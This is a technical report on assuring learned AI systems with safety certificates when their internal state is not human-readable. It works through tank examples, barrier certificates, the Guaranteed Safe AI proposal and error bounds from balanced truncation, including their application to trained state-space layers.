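# Can learned systems be assured without a human-readable state variable?

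## What a state variable is and what safety arguments ask of it

A state variable is one of the quantities that describe a system's condition at a given moment, such as the water level in a tank or the speed of an aircraft. A system's state variables together make up its state. Unlike other sets of measurements, the state lets anyone who also knows the future inputs work out the system's future behaviour without knowing its past. Much of safety engineering relies on this property. Engineers pick a few state variables, write down how they change, and show that they stay within limits.

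A large neural network comes with no such list. Its behaviour comes from training on data, and it computes with thousands or millions of numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning. To assure such a system is to give good reasons for confidence that it will operate safely. Engineers can test the network, but they cannot simply repeat the argument that works for a tank. They might be able to extract a reduced state, a shorter list of numbers that approximates the full state. Whether that would help depends first on what the old arguments require, then on how small the error is, how certain engineers can be of its size, and perhaps whether anyone can read the reduced state. A water tank can illustrate most of what the old arguments require.

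### A safety argument in one line

Control theory describes a system with four terms. Besides the state there are inputs, which are whatever reaches the system from outside (commands and disturbances alike), and outputs, which are the quantities that someone observes or cares about. The dynamics are the rule F that turns the present state and input into the next state:

next state = F(state, input)

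Take a tank that drains a tenth of its contents every minute while a pipe adds between 0 and 1 units of water. Its state is a single number, the level, and its dynamics are

next level = 0.9 × level + inflow

The tank overflows above 12, and only the range of the inflow is known in advance. If the level is at most 10, then a minute later it is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, whatever the inflow within that range. The same calculation applies every minute, so a tank that starts at or below 10 stays there forever and never overflows. Simulation cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many possible inflow sequences and each continues without end.

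The number 10 comes from the dynamics. A cap c works if 0.9c + 1 is no larger than c, which is true exactly when c is at least 10. Any cap between 10 and the limit of 12 would do. If the inflow could reach 1.3, the smallest workable cap would be 13 and the argument would correctly fail, because a steady inflow of 1.3 pushes the level past 12.

Suppose the drain formula has a small modelling error, so that the true next level can exceed the predicted one by up to e. The cap must then satisfy 0.9c + 1 + e ≤ c, which gives c ≥ 10 + 10e. The error raises the minimum cap by ten times e because nine tenths of every past error is still in the tank a minute later. With a limit of 12, e can be at most 0.2.

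### Invariant sets, barriers and reachability

The levels from 0 to 10 form an invariant set, a set of states that the system cannot leave under any permitted input. *Geometric theory for constrained linear systems*, a set of course notes, defines invariant sets for linear systems of any dimension. An invariant set proves safety if it contains every possible starting state and no unsafe one. It is the simplest example of a certificate, a checkable mathematical object that shows a system stays within safe limits. Finding a certificate can be hard, but checking an invariant set only requires looking one step ahead from each state in it, because if no single step leaves the set, no sequence of steps does.

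A barrier certificate expresses the same idea as a function of the state. For the tank, one such function is B = level − 10. It is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state, and no permitted step raises it from 0 or below to above 0. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) develops the method for continuous systems and for hybrid ones, which mix smooth motion with sudden switches. The method's main attraction is that one function with the right properties rules out every bad trajectory, so nobody has to compute where the system goes. For systems with polynomial dynamics, convex optimisation (a well-understood and efficient kind of search) can construct such a function.

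The 2007 framework also covers random disturbances, where the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The usual construction takes a function that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not rise on average as the system moves. If the function starts at 0.01, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, by Prajna and Rantzer, derives a converse, from safety to the existence of a certificate. This is useful when a search for a certificate fails, because it bears on whether one exists.

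Reachability analysis computes where the system goes. Forward analysis starts from a set of states and finds every state that could follow. For example, a tank whose state starts between 0 and 5 is between 0 and 5.5 after one minute and between 0 and 5.95 after two, and the upper bound approaches 10 but never reaches it. Backward analysis starts from failure. *Contract2Reach* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the set of starting states from which the system enters the failure set within a given time, whatever the controller does. A car heading for a wall ten metres away at motorway speed is already in the tube, because braking can't prevent the crash. From any state outside the tube, some choice of control avoids failure for at least the given time.

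### Why the number of variables matters

For the tank, a safe set is an interval, and anyone can check it by hand. With more state variables, someone has to search for the set. The standard numerical method for backward reachability lays a grid over the state space and computes a value at every point. With 100 points per dimension, four state variables need 10^8 points and six need 10^12. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates that storing one number at each point of a similar six-dimensional grid, with 101 points per dimension, takes several terabytes, not counting control laws or obstacles. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit for grid methods at roughly six dimensions on standard hardware. A robot arm usually has at least two state variables per joint, so three joints are enough to reach that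 limit. A state of 300 numbers would need 10^600 points, more than any hardware will ever store.

Researchers avoid the grid by training a neural network to approximate the values. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) learned backward reachable tubes on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also applied their method to small racing cars whose controller takes in more than 16,000 numbers at a time. So high dimension does not rule out a useful safety controller.

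It does make a certificate harder to obtain. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) compares learned methods on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, flying among spheres between a floor and a ceiling. DeepReach, an existing method trained afresh for each scene, labelled some states safe from which its own safety policy crashed. Its collision rate ranged from 0.10% to 13.2% of simulated flights, depending on the setting. The new method reduced this to between 0.004% and 0.16%, partly by not labelling doubtful regions safe, and in the scenes with dense obstacles it recovered only 79% of the reference safe set. Those are good numbers for a learned method, but they are frequencies measured on test scenes, whereas the tank argument gave a bound for every inflow and for all time.

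The exponential count applies to methods that tabulate the state space point by point, and some systems have enough structure to avoid it. The robotics textbook's example is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, where a small matrix replaces the grid. For 300 state variables, that matrix has 90,000 entries, which a laptop handles easily. How small a state has to be therefore depends on its dynamics. A reduced state of a few hundred numbers might be manageable if it evolves linearly but intractable otherwise.

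### Four demands, and a fifth

The tank argument worked because the level met four conditions.

The level was closed, meaning that its next value depended only on its present value and the inflow. Suppose sediment sometimes clogs the drain, so the tank keeps 95% of its contents each minute instead of 90%, and nobody tracks the sediment. A tank at 10 can then rise to 10.5, and with full inflow it passes 12 in five minutes. The level is still a good measurement, but it is no longer a state, because two tanks with the same level and inflow can have different levels a minute later. Of the conditions on a state, shortening the list of variables is most likely to break closure, because the variables the engineer left out may still affect those that remain.

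The level was also a single number, which made it small enough to work with. And it was linked to the hazard, because overflow is defined in terms of the level. The water's temperature might be just as compact and predictable, but proving that it stays between 5 and 20 degrees would not help show that the water won't overflow.

The remaining condition is a known error, meaning a bound on the error that holds at every step. A model that is exact for 999 minutes and 3 units too low in the thousandth has an average error of only 0.003, but a tank at 10 can overflow in that last minute. Closure and error are partly interchangeable, because an engineer can treat a missing variable as an unknown disturbance. At a level of 10, the untracked sediment causes a disturbance of up to 0.5 units a minute. That bound is valid but exceeds the 0.2 that the limit allows, so the engineer must either measure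 the sediment or give up the proof.

A model can predict well without meeting these conditions. In *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) considers the learned models that robots and autonomous vehicles use to predict how their surroundings will change. Zou finds that they forecast effectively, but that uncertainty bounds, operating assumptions and safety constraints often remain outside the model. In this report's terms, the state of such a model may be closed enough to predict well on average, even though its error is unknown and it has no link to the hazard.

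None of this requires that anyone can read the state. Suppose two tanks have levels h1 and h2, and an engineer records only the mixtures z1 = 3 × h1 − 2 × h2 and z2 = h1 + h2. Neither mixture is the level of a tank, but together they carry the same information as h1 and h2, and the limit h1 ≤ 12 becomes z1 + 2 × z2 ≤ 60. Every safe set in the old variables has a counterpart in the new ones, which a computer can check just as easily. The proof does need a trustworthy formula from z1 and z2 to the hazard, but that is a much weaker requirement than a readable state, in which people can name each component and relate it to the hazard.

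Readability is best treated as a fifth, separate demand. It may matter for other reasons, since someone has to decide whether the formula for the hazard is right, and an operator may need to understand an alarm. It can also be met without the other four. For example, many language models write out their reasoning in words, which people can read whether or not it determines what the model does next.

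The question of whether learned systems can be assured without a human-readable state variable therefore covers two cases. A network might have a compact but unreadable state, made up of a few dozen numbers that meet the four technical demands but match no named quantity. A certificate is then possible in principle, and the dispute is whether people should accept one they cannot interpret. Or the network might have no compact state at all, because its future behaviour depends on so many separate quantities that any short list of them leaves a large error. In that case, better tools for reading the network would not make the tank argument work, and any guarantee would need a different basis.

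### Three clocks

A state is relative to a notion of time, and a language model has at least three.

One way to define time in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is to count layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it carries a vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector. With the layer number as time, this is a dynamical system in the ordinary sense. The full state is the residual stream at all positions at once, because attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on earlier ones, mixes information between positions. With vectors of 5,000 numbers and a text of 1,000 tokens, the state contains 5 million numbers. Unlike in the tank, the rule F changes from layer to layer, and the run stops after a fixed number of layers, so "stays within limits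 forever" becomes "is within limits at the end".

Time can also be counted in tokens, which the model reads or writes one at a time. An argument about a long conversation has to count time this way. The state is then the stored context, which consists of the intermediate results that a transformer keeps in memory for all the earlier tokens. Attention uses these results when the model processes a new token, so the residual stream at the latest position does not by itself determine what comes next. The stored context grows with every token. In the standard design, each layer stores two vectors per token, so a model with 50 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers adds half a million numbers to its state at every step. After 100,000 tokens, the state holds 50 billion numbers.

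The stored context is computed from the text, so the text itself can serve as a much shorter state. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and the text still gets longer at each step. Every model has a maximum context length, which eventually stops the growth, but at a size far beyond any grid. Recurrent networks avoid this growth. A state-space layer, the building block of architectures such as S4 and Mamba, updates a state of fixed size at each token. With time counted in tokens, it has the same form as the tank but many more numbers, so these layers are the natural place to try the classical reduction methods first.

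The last clock counts steps in an environment. In each step, an agent, which is a model that acts through tools, issues a command and sees the result. The full state includes the agent's stored context and the files, databases, machines or people in the environment. No description of the network alone can be closed on this clock, because the same command from the same context can delete a scratch file on one computer and the only copy of a customer database on another. Most of the hazards people worry about are facts about the environment, so the link to the hazard is easiest to state on this clock, but the full state is also largest and least known.

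What counts as state and what counts as fixed depends on the clock in use. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that AI alignment needs formal control theory and divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware up to social institutions, each with its own state variables. In Perrier's example for training, the state is the vector of the network's weights, which every update changes. After training, the weights are fixed and belong to the rule F, and the state is what varies while the model runs. A bound obtained on one clock may not hold on another. For instance, a reduced residual stream that predicts the last layer well may not predict what happens over the next thousand tokens.

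### A programme that starts from an explicit world model

The best-known proposal for bringing this style of argument to advanced AI, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), works on the environment clock. It describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper notes that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, although the aim is usually to establish something about outcomes.

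In this framework, the relevant state is that of the world model. The AI system can remain uninterpretable if the verifier can establish that the system or its output satisfies the specification. But Dalrymple and colleagues say people should ideally be able to understand the world model, because they have to trust that it is correct. They rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified to be a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world.

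This proposal meets the demands above through "sound abstraction". A sound abstraction consists of a simpler state space, a relation that specifies which simple states may stand for a given real one, and dynamics on the simple states that allow for everything the real system might do. The reduced state's error is thus included in the model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50. This prediction is imprecise but can be true and sufficient. Critics doubt that anyone could check such a model against the real world at the scale the proposal needs. This dispute bears on any certificate proved for a model and then applied to the real system.

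Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000. For long-running agents, either ε has to be very small or operators have to keep renewing guarantees that cover short periods.

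The largest publicly described effort in this family is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple, who founded the programme, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had dropped its plan to fund specialised machine-learning teams because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and turned the programme's demonstrations towards cybersecurity.

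Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to mathematical tools. The original hope was that governments would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely and aims to make society more resilient instead. The technical ambition has, if anything, grown, since the planned modelling language should handle infinite-dimensional state spaces and support barrier functions among other certificates. Where a neural network controls something as complex as a power grid, Ammann expects that a direct proof may be infeasible and proposes training a second network as the certificate, which a small trusted program then checks.

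Most of this is still theory. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said that there was nothing yet for outsiders to try on the world-modelling side and that useful tools should arrive at the end of 2027, when the programme ends. The world models are meant to be explicit and symbolic, and to rest on scientific theories that people can audit, so the programme does not depend on extracting a state from a trained network. A proof may still use neural networks, for example as approximate solutions to a physical equation, but Dalrymple requires the proof itself to show that their approximation error is low.

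## Reducing a linear state by balanced truncation

Since the 1980s, engineers have been able to use balanced truncation to shorten the state of a linear system and bound the resulting error before running the shorter model. If a reduced state can support a safety argument for any system, it should do so for a linear one. Whether any of this carries over to a trained network depends on which conditions the proof uses and whether it bounds the right kind of error.

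Balanced truncation preserves the link from inputs to outputs and can discard everything else. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* (Rahn, 2001) gives the example of a pendulum that carries a tank partly filled with fluid. Someone who can only twist the pivot and only cares about the pendulum's angle does not need to know where all the fluid is. A smaller model will do if it gives nearly the same angle for every twist. In a safety argument, the hazard therefore has to be among the outputs, because the method may discard anything that does not affect them.

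### The procedure

The first step is to write the system with three matrices:

x' = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Here x is the state, x' its rate of change, u the input and y the output. As an example, take two tanks fed by the same inflow u, where the second drains ten times as fast as the first and the output is their total contents:

x1' = −x1 + u, x2' = −10·x2 + u, y = x1 + x2

All quantities are deviations from normal operation, so they can be negative. Engineers also write this system as G(s) = 1/(s+1) + 1/(s+10), a formula that gives its response to inputs of different frequencies. Setting s to 0 gives the response to a constant input.

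The next step computes two Gramians, matrices that measure how much each direction of the state matters. Qian, Tabeart and colleagues (2021), in *Model Reduction of Linear Dynamical Systems via Balancing for Bayesian Inference*, explain both in terms of energy, meaning the integral of a signal's square over time. The reachability Gramian P shows how strongly inputs excite each direction. The least input energy that drives the system from rest to a state x is xᵀP⁻¹x, so a direction in which P is large is cheap to reach. The observability Gramian Q shows how strongly each direction appears in the output: a system released from x with no further input produces output energy xᵀQx. Both matrices come from linear equations, without any simulation:

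AP + PAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0, AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0

In the example, P and Q happen to be equal. Their diagonal entries are 0.5 for the slow tank and 0.05 for the fast one, and their off-diagonal entries are 1/11, because the same inflow fills both tanks.

Rahn explains that dropping the directions that are hardest to observe can fail. If inputs excite such a direction very easily, a small input can push the state far enough along it to change the output noticeably. The method therefore changes coordinates until both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix, so that each new coordinate is exactly as easy to reach as it is to observe. To find these coordinates, Qian and colleagues factor P as RRᵀ and Q as LLᵀ, then compute the singular value decomposition of LᵀR, which splits that matrix into independent directions ordered by strength. These strengths are the Hankel singular values. They equal the square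 roots of the eigenvalues of PQ and stay the same whatever units or coordinates the engineer started with. For the two tanks, they are 0.518 and 0.032.

The last step is the cut. The engineer keeps the coordinates with the largest Hankel values and deletes the rows and columns that belong to the rest. Keeping one coordinate of the two gives

z' = −1.328·z + 1.172·u, y ≈ 1.172·z

or 1.375/(s+1.328) in the other notation. At the start z stands for roughly 0.98·x1 + 0.19·x2, which is not the level of either tank. Balanced coordinates are usually mixtures like this one, so the method tends to produce a state that is compact but not readable.

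### The error bound and its conditions

Take the size of a signal to be the square root of its energy. A system's energy gain is then the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. The error between the full and the reduced model is itself the output of a linear system, which runs both models on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. The central theorem of balanced truncation bounds its energy gain:

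largest dropped Hankel value ≤ energy gain of the error ≤ 2 × sum of the dropped Hankel values

Repeated values count once in the sum. The upper bound is usually named after Dale Enns and Keith Glover, who published proofs in 1984. An engineer can use it to choose the number of states from the error the application tolerates. Rahn points out that the truncation is not necessarily the best possible for its size, but it takes little computation and its error has a definite limit, whereas many approximations in physics come only with an estimate of the error's order of magnitude.

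For the two tanks, the theorem places the error between 0.032 and 0.065. A constant inflow of 1 brings the full system to a total of 1.100 and the reduced model to 1.035, so the error equals the upper bound of 0.065. Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2022) note in *On the Tightness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound* that the bound is always exact when the cut removes a single distinct value. They prove that it is also exact for a wider family of single-input, single-output systems whose dropped directions share a certain symmetry, and that a constant input produces the worst error in these systems. They came across the effect in a model of a power network. Engineers therefore cannot count on the true error being well below the bound.

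The proof requires a linear system whose matrices do not change over time. The system must also be stable, so that the effect of any input dies away, and must start at rest. If it does not start at rest, the error can exceed the bound. Suppose the fast tank starts at 1 and the slow one at 0. The true total is 1, but the reduced model, started from the matching value z = 0.19, gives 0.22. The initial error of 0.78 is twelve times the bound, although it fades quickly. Qian and colleagues treat the case in which the starting state is the main unknown. They replace the reachability Gramian with the statistical spread of possible starting states, and the reduced model keeps the stability and error guarantees. The spread has to be compatible with the dynamics, and where it is not, they modify it first.

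The standard Gramians are also computed over an infinite time horizon. Rahn remarks that Gramians computed over a finite time do not lead to this error bound. *An L²_T-error bound for time-limited balanced truncation* (2019) later partly filled this gap with a bound on the error's energy over a fixed period, derived by removing the time-limited singular values step by step and adding up the errors. This bound is useful for a system that runs for a known time and then stops.

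### Energy gain and peak gain

The overflow argument needed an error bound that holds at every moment, which a bound on energy does not provide. An error of 1 that lasts for 0.01 time units has a size of only 0.1 when measured by the square root of its energy. An input that never stops, such as the inflow to a tank, has infinite energy, so the bound limits only the error's long-run root mean square.

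The relevant quantity is the peak gain, the largest momentary output that an input of momentary size at most 1 can produce. Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, draw the same distinction and describe controllers designed to keep the peak gain small. For a linear system with one input and one output, the peak gain equals the area under the absolute value of the impulse response, which is the output after a single brief pulse. In the tank example, the error's impulse response is

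e^(−t) + e^(−10t) − 1.375·e^(−1.328t)

The impulse response of the error is positive until t = 0.13, negative until t = 0.97 and positive again afterwards. Under a constant inflow of +1, the negative part cancels some of the positive part, leaving an error of 0.065. Nothing cancels if the inflow has been +1 for a long time, switches to −1 at 0.97 time units before the present and returns to +1 at 0.13 before it. The error is then 0.183, which is the peak gain and nearly three times the energy gain.

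At that moment the true total is 0.04 above normal, while the reduced model gives 0.14 below normal. An engineer who allowed for an error of 0.065 would wrongly conclude that the total was certainly below normal. For a limit on momentary values, the safety margin has to cover the peak gain of the error times the largest input.

Suppose the engineer instead ignores the fast tank and keeps the level of the slow one. The error is then 1/(s+10), whose energy gain and peak gain are both 0.100. This is worse than balanced truncation by energy (0.100 against 0.065) but much better by peak (0.100 against 0.183), and anybody can read the remaining state. One two-tank example doesn't establish a general rule, but it does show that Hankel values rank directions by their effect on energy, and that this ranking can be a poor guide for someone who cares about peaks.

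How far apart can the two gains be? *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (1987), by Boyd and Doyle, warns that a system can respond weakly at every frequency and still greatly amplify the peaks of a signal. But the amplification has a limit. For a system with n states,

peak gain ≤ (2n + 1) × energy gain

The paper credits the continuous-time version to Gohberg and Doyle. Here n is the number of states in the error system, which contains the states of both models. For the tanks n is 3, and the inequality guarantees only a peak error below 0.45. For a system of 1,000 states reduced to 50, the factor is 2,101, so an engineer using the inequality alone to guarantee a peak error of 0.1 would need an energy error below 0.00005.

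There are better ways to get the figure. Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992), in *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems*, start from an inequality that uses all the Hankel values of a system without a direct path from input to output:

largest Hankel value ≤ peak gain ≤ 2 × sum of all Hankel values

Balakrishnan and Boyd state the inequality for discrete time and note that their bounds extend to continuous time. The error system of the tanks has Hankel values of about 0.064, 0.058 and 0.027, so its peak gain is at most 0.298. To tighten the bound, they add up the first N terms of the impulse response exactly and apply the inequality only to the remainder. The gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks to zero as N grows. A response that fades slowly needs many terms, and they knew of no way to avoid this.

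A cruder bound can be enough for short runs. *Numerical computation and new output bounds for time-limited balanced truncation* (2019) uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the error at any moment by the energy of the input and the energy of the difference between the two impulse responses. The argument works for a linear model reduced by any method. For the tanks, its continuous-time form limits the error at any moment to 0.140 times the size of the input, where size is the square root of energy. The size of a steady inflow of 1 grows as the square root of time, so after about 1.7 time units this bound is weaker than the bound of 0.183 that holds for all time.

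An engineer with a stable linear system can therefore obtain the kind of error bound a safety argument needs. The standard theorem bounds only the energy of the error, so bounding its peak takes a separate calculation.

### When the Hankel values fall slowly

How much a system can shrink depends on how quickly its Hankel values fall. Suppose a system has 1,000 states, its largest value is 1, and each value is half the one before. Keeping six states is enough to bring the energy bound below 0.1. If the values instead fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, keeping 100 states still leaves a bound of 4.6, and getting below 0.1 takes about 950 states. Each dropped value is small in this second case, but the bound adds up many of them.

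The error can be small even when the upper bound is large. A large lower bound rules this out for every stable linear model with r states, not only the one that balanced truncation finds. The Hankel values are the singular values of the map from past inputs to future outputs. A model with r states can pass on at most r independent pieces of information about the past, so its map must differ from the true one by at least the (r + 1)th largest Hankel value.

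The extreme case is a delay line, which outputs its input N steps later. Its state consists of the last N inputs. Each is equally easy to set and equally visible in later output, so all N Hankel values equal 1. Any linear model with fewer states, whatever reduction method produced it, has an error gain of at least 1, which is no better than predicting zero every time. A network that has to repeat arbitrary text from far back faces the same difficulty, because it needs everything it stores.

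The result also depends on how the inputs are weighted. The standard reachability Gramian treats all input signals alike, including many that the system will never receive. Weighting it by the inputs observed in practice can make the Hankel singular values fall faster, but the guarantee then covers only similar inputs.

### Unstable systems

If the first tank has no drain, its level stays where the inflow left it, so the output energy after a single pulse is infinite and the observability Gramian does not exist. The same happens in any system where part of the state that affects the output persists forever or grows without input.

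One remedy is to separate the state into parts and truncate only the stable part. *Model reduction by balanced truncation of dominant Lure systems* (2020) does something similar for Lure systems, which consist of a linear system with a nonlinear element in a feedback loop. The method keeps the dominant part of the linear dynamics and applies balanced truncation to the rest. The engineer controls the error bound by choosing how many states to keep. The method also isolates the nonlinear element and leaves it unchanged, which works best when the nonlinear part is small and the linear part is large.

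Another remedy is to balance the system together with a controller that stabilises it. Kawano (2021), in *Controller Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Generalized Differential Balancing*, extends one such method, linear quadratic Gaussian balancing, to nonlinear systems. The method produces a reduced controller, but Kawano notes that even for linear systems it is unclear whether that controller stabilises the full system. A related method, H-infinity balancing, has conditions under which the reduced controller stabilises the full system.

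### Nonlinear systems

Balanced truncation relies on linearity throughout. In a nonlinear system, how easily an input excites a direction depends on the current state, so there may be no single pair of Gramians that describes the whole system.

Kawano's generalised differential balancing uses the difference between two neighbouring trajectories, which obeys linear equations whose coefficients vary with the state. Kawano looks for two constant matrices that satisfy the Gramian conditions, written as inequalities, at every state. If they exist, the engineer balances and truncates as before, and the reduced model stays stable. For systems whose inputs enter linearly and whose outputs are linear in the state, the usual error bound of twice the sum of the dropped values also holds, but only if the dynamics are odd around some point, meaning that mirroring the state through that point reverses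 its motion. Pendulums and some springs have this symmetry. The tanh function, a common activation in recurrent networks, has it too, but the constant offsets in a trained network usually break it.

The harder condition is that the matrices exist, and Kawano says it is not clear in general when they do. In their strict form, the conditions force the system to have a single resting state for each constant input and to approach it from any starting state. A circuit that stores one bit fails them because it has two resting states under the same input. For the same reason, the conditions may exclude much of what makes a recurrent network useful. Even where the method applies, it bounds only energy. Peak gain can no longer be calculated from an impulse response, because a nonlinear system's response to many pulses is not the sum of its responses to each.

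### Bilinear and quadratic systems

Some theories stay closer to the linear one by allowing only certain nonlinear terms. In a bilinear system, the input may multiply the state. For example, the outflow from a tank may depend on both the drain valve's opening and the water level. Redmann (2018), in *Type II balanced truncation for deterministic bilinear control systems*, reports that the Gramians in use until then described such systems only near the resting state and had no proved error bound. Redmann's new Gramians account for a cap k on the input by adding k²/2 to the diagonal of A. They give an error bound with the same structure as the linear one, for every input that stays below k. The cap cannot be large, because the modified system still has to be stable. For a tank that drains at rate 1, k has to be below 1.41, and lower still when the terms that multiply input and state are included.

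A bound on momentary error also exists. Becker and Hartmann (2018), in *Infinite-Dimensional Bilinear and Stochastic Balanced Truncation with Error Bounds*, measure the difference between two bilinear systems by a number D, the trace norm of the difference between their Hankel operators (the maps from past inputs to future outputs). In the linear case, D is the sum of the Hankel values of the error system, or 0.149 for the two tanks. For m inputs, the outputs of the two systems never differ by more than 4√m × D × the largest input. This bounds the peak error, as safety limits require, but it has two drawbacks. Engineers can compute D only after making the cut, from the Gramians of both models together, and not from the list of dropped values. The theorem also limits the total size of the input, so with one input held at 1, it covers less than one time unit.

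Quadratic-bilinear systems add products of state variables, and engineers can rewrite many other nonlinear systems in this form by introducing extra variables. Redmann (2026), in *Tree-based solution representations for quadratic bilinear systems*, proves what the paper describes as the first error bound for reducing them. The bound applies to the output at each moment of a fixed period, but it includes a factor that depends on the input and grows quickly with time. Redmann gives a sufficient condition for that factor to be finite. An input of constant size 1 that enters both the additive and the multiplying terms meets this condition only for about the first 0.7 time units. Some terms in the bound also do not contain the dropped Hankel values explicitly, and Redmann leaves open whether small dropped values make the bound small. So an engineer can calculate the bound for a given cut, but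 can't yet use the Hankel values to predict whether the cut will be good.

### Stochastic systems

Noise added to the input changes little, because it acts as another input to the linear model. Noise that multiplies the state, as when a drain clogs and clears at random, is harder to handle. Becker and Hartmann cite a 2014 counterexample showing that no fixed multiple of the sum of the dropped values bounds the error for all such systems. An engineer who relied on such a bound could therefore drop small values and get an error far larger than expected.

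Becker and Hartmann prove two bounds in terms of D instead. One limits the error in the average output, and the other limits the average size of the error at any moment. Both averages are taken over the noise, so the bounds do not exclude a large error in a particular run. They might still support a probabilistic certificate, since a small average error makes a large one unlikely, but they could not support an argument that has to cover every run.

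The choice of Gramian also matters for stochastic systems. According to Redmann's 2018 paper, a different reachability Gramian, which inspired the bilinear version with a capped input, gives an energy-type error bound. Researchers could not prove such a bound with the usual Gramian. The different Gramian has to satisfy an inequality because the corresponding equation may have no suitable solution.

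## Applying balanced truncation to trained recurrent layers

The recurrence inside some state-space layers is a linear system that balanced truncation can handle, so researchers have tried the method on trained networks.

### Inside a state-space layer

A layer of the S4 type updates its state x with each new input u and produces an output y:

next x = Ax + Bu, y = Cx + Du

Training sets the four matrices, which then stay the same for every token. With one state variable, A = 0.9 and B = 1, the layer is the same system as the draining tank. Trained layers usually have a few hundred state variables. Nonlinear functions act on the outputs between layers, so the network is nonlinear even though each recurrence is linear.

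Such a layer meets the conditions of the truncation bound because its matrices are fixed, its state starts at zero, and designers can build in stability. In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) assemble the state matrix A from small rotation matrices and multiply each by a factor below 1, so the effect of every input fades. An engineer can then compute the Hankel values from the weights alone.

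Mamba layers break these conditions because A, B and C depend on the current input, which allows a layer to store some tokens and skip others. Suppose a layer has one state variable, which ordinary words leave unchanged (A = 1) and a full stop resets to zero (A = 0). The effect of a word on later outputs then depends on whether a full stop has come since. The layer therefore has no single impulse response, and no single pair of Gramians describes it.

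An engineer could look for one pair of Gramians that works for every possible input, much as Kawano does for every state of a nonlinear system. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, consider this too restrictive in practice. In a layer with one state variable, for example, the observability Gramian has to be at least C²/(1 − A²), which is 5.3 × C² when A is 0.9 and 500 × C² when A is 0.999. When A is 1, no finite value works. A Mamba layer retains information by bringing A close to 1, so the inputs that make it retain information also require a large Gramian.

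### Training a layer to have a short state

Researchers were already using Hankel values to guide the choice of state size in 2023. In *Laughing Hyena Distillery*, Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2023) fitted a small linear recurrence to each convolution filter in Hyena, a type of language model that is built on long convolutions and has no short state of its own. The filters' Hankel values suggested using 16 state variables for each. With 16, a model of 154 million parameters scored 43.1% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 43.2% for the original model. With 8, it scored zero on LAMBADA, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending, fell only from 34.1% to 32.7%.

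In S4-type layers, ordinary training often produces Hankel values that fall slowly, which makes truncation work badly. Schwerdtner and colleagues therefore add the sum of all layers' Hankel values to the training loss. This sum is differentiable everywhere, although the individual values are not, so standard training methods can reduce it. After training, they truncate each layer and do not retrain. Their tasks include classifying images read pixel by pixel and film reviews read character by character. In PATH-X, the network reads 16,384 pixels and decides whether a line connects two points, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

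| Task | State variables dropped | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Hankel values penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images in greyscale | 80% | 21% | 81% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| IMDB film reviews | 80% | 51% | 87% |
| PATH-X | 60% | 56% | 88% |
| PATH-X | 80% | 50% | 54% |

On PATH, a version of the line task with smaller images, the penalty barely changed the Hankel singular values, and removing 80% of the state variables reduced accuracy to chance. The theory predicts this because these values determine how much error truncation can introduce.

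Training therefore partly determines how compact a layer's state can be. The method does not help with existing models, because no linear change of coordinates alters the Hankel values. The accuracies are also averages over test examples, whereas the truncation bound covers every input. If a truncation retains 99% of the sum of the Hankel values, the energy gain of the layer's error is at most 2% of that sum, and whether that is small enough depends on the hazard.

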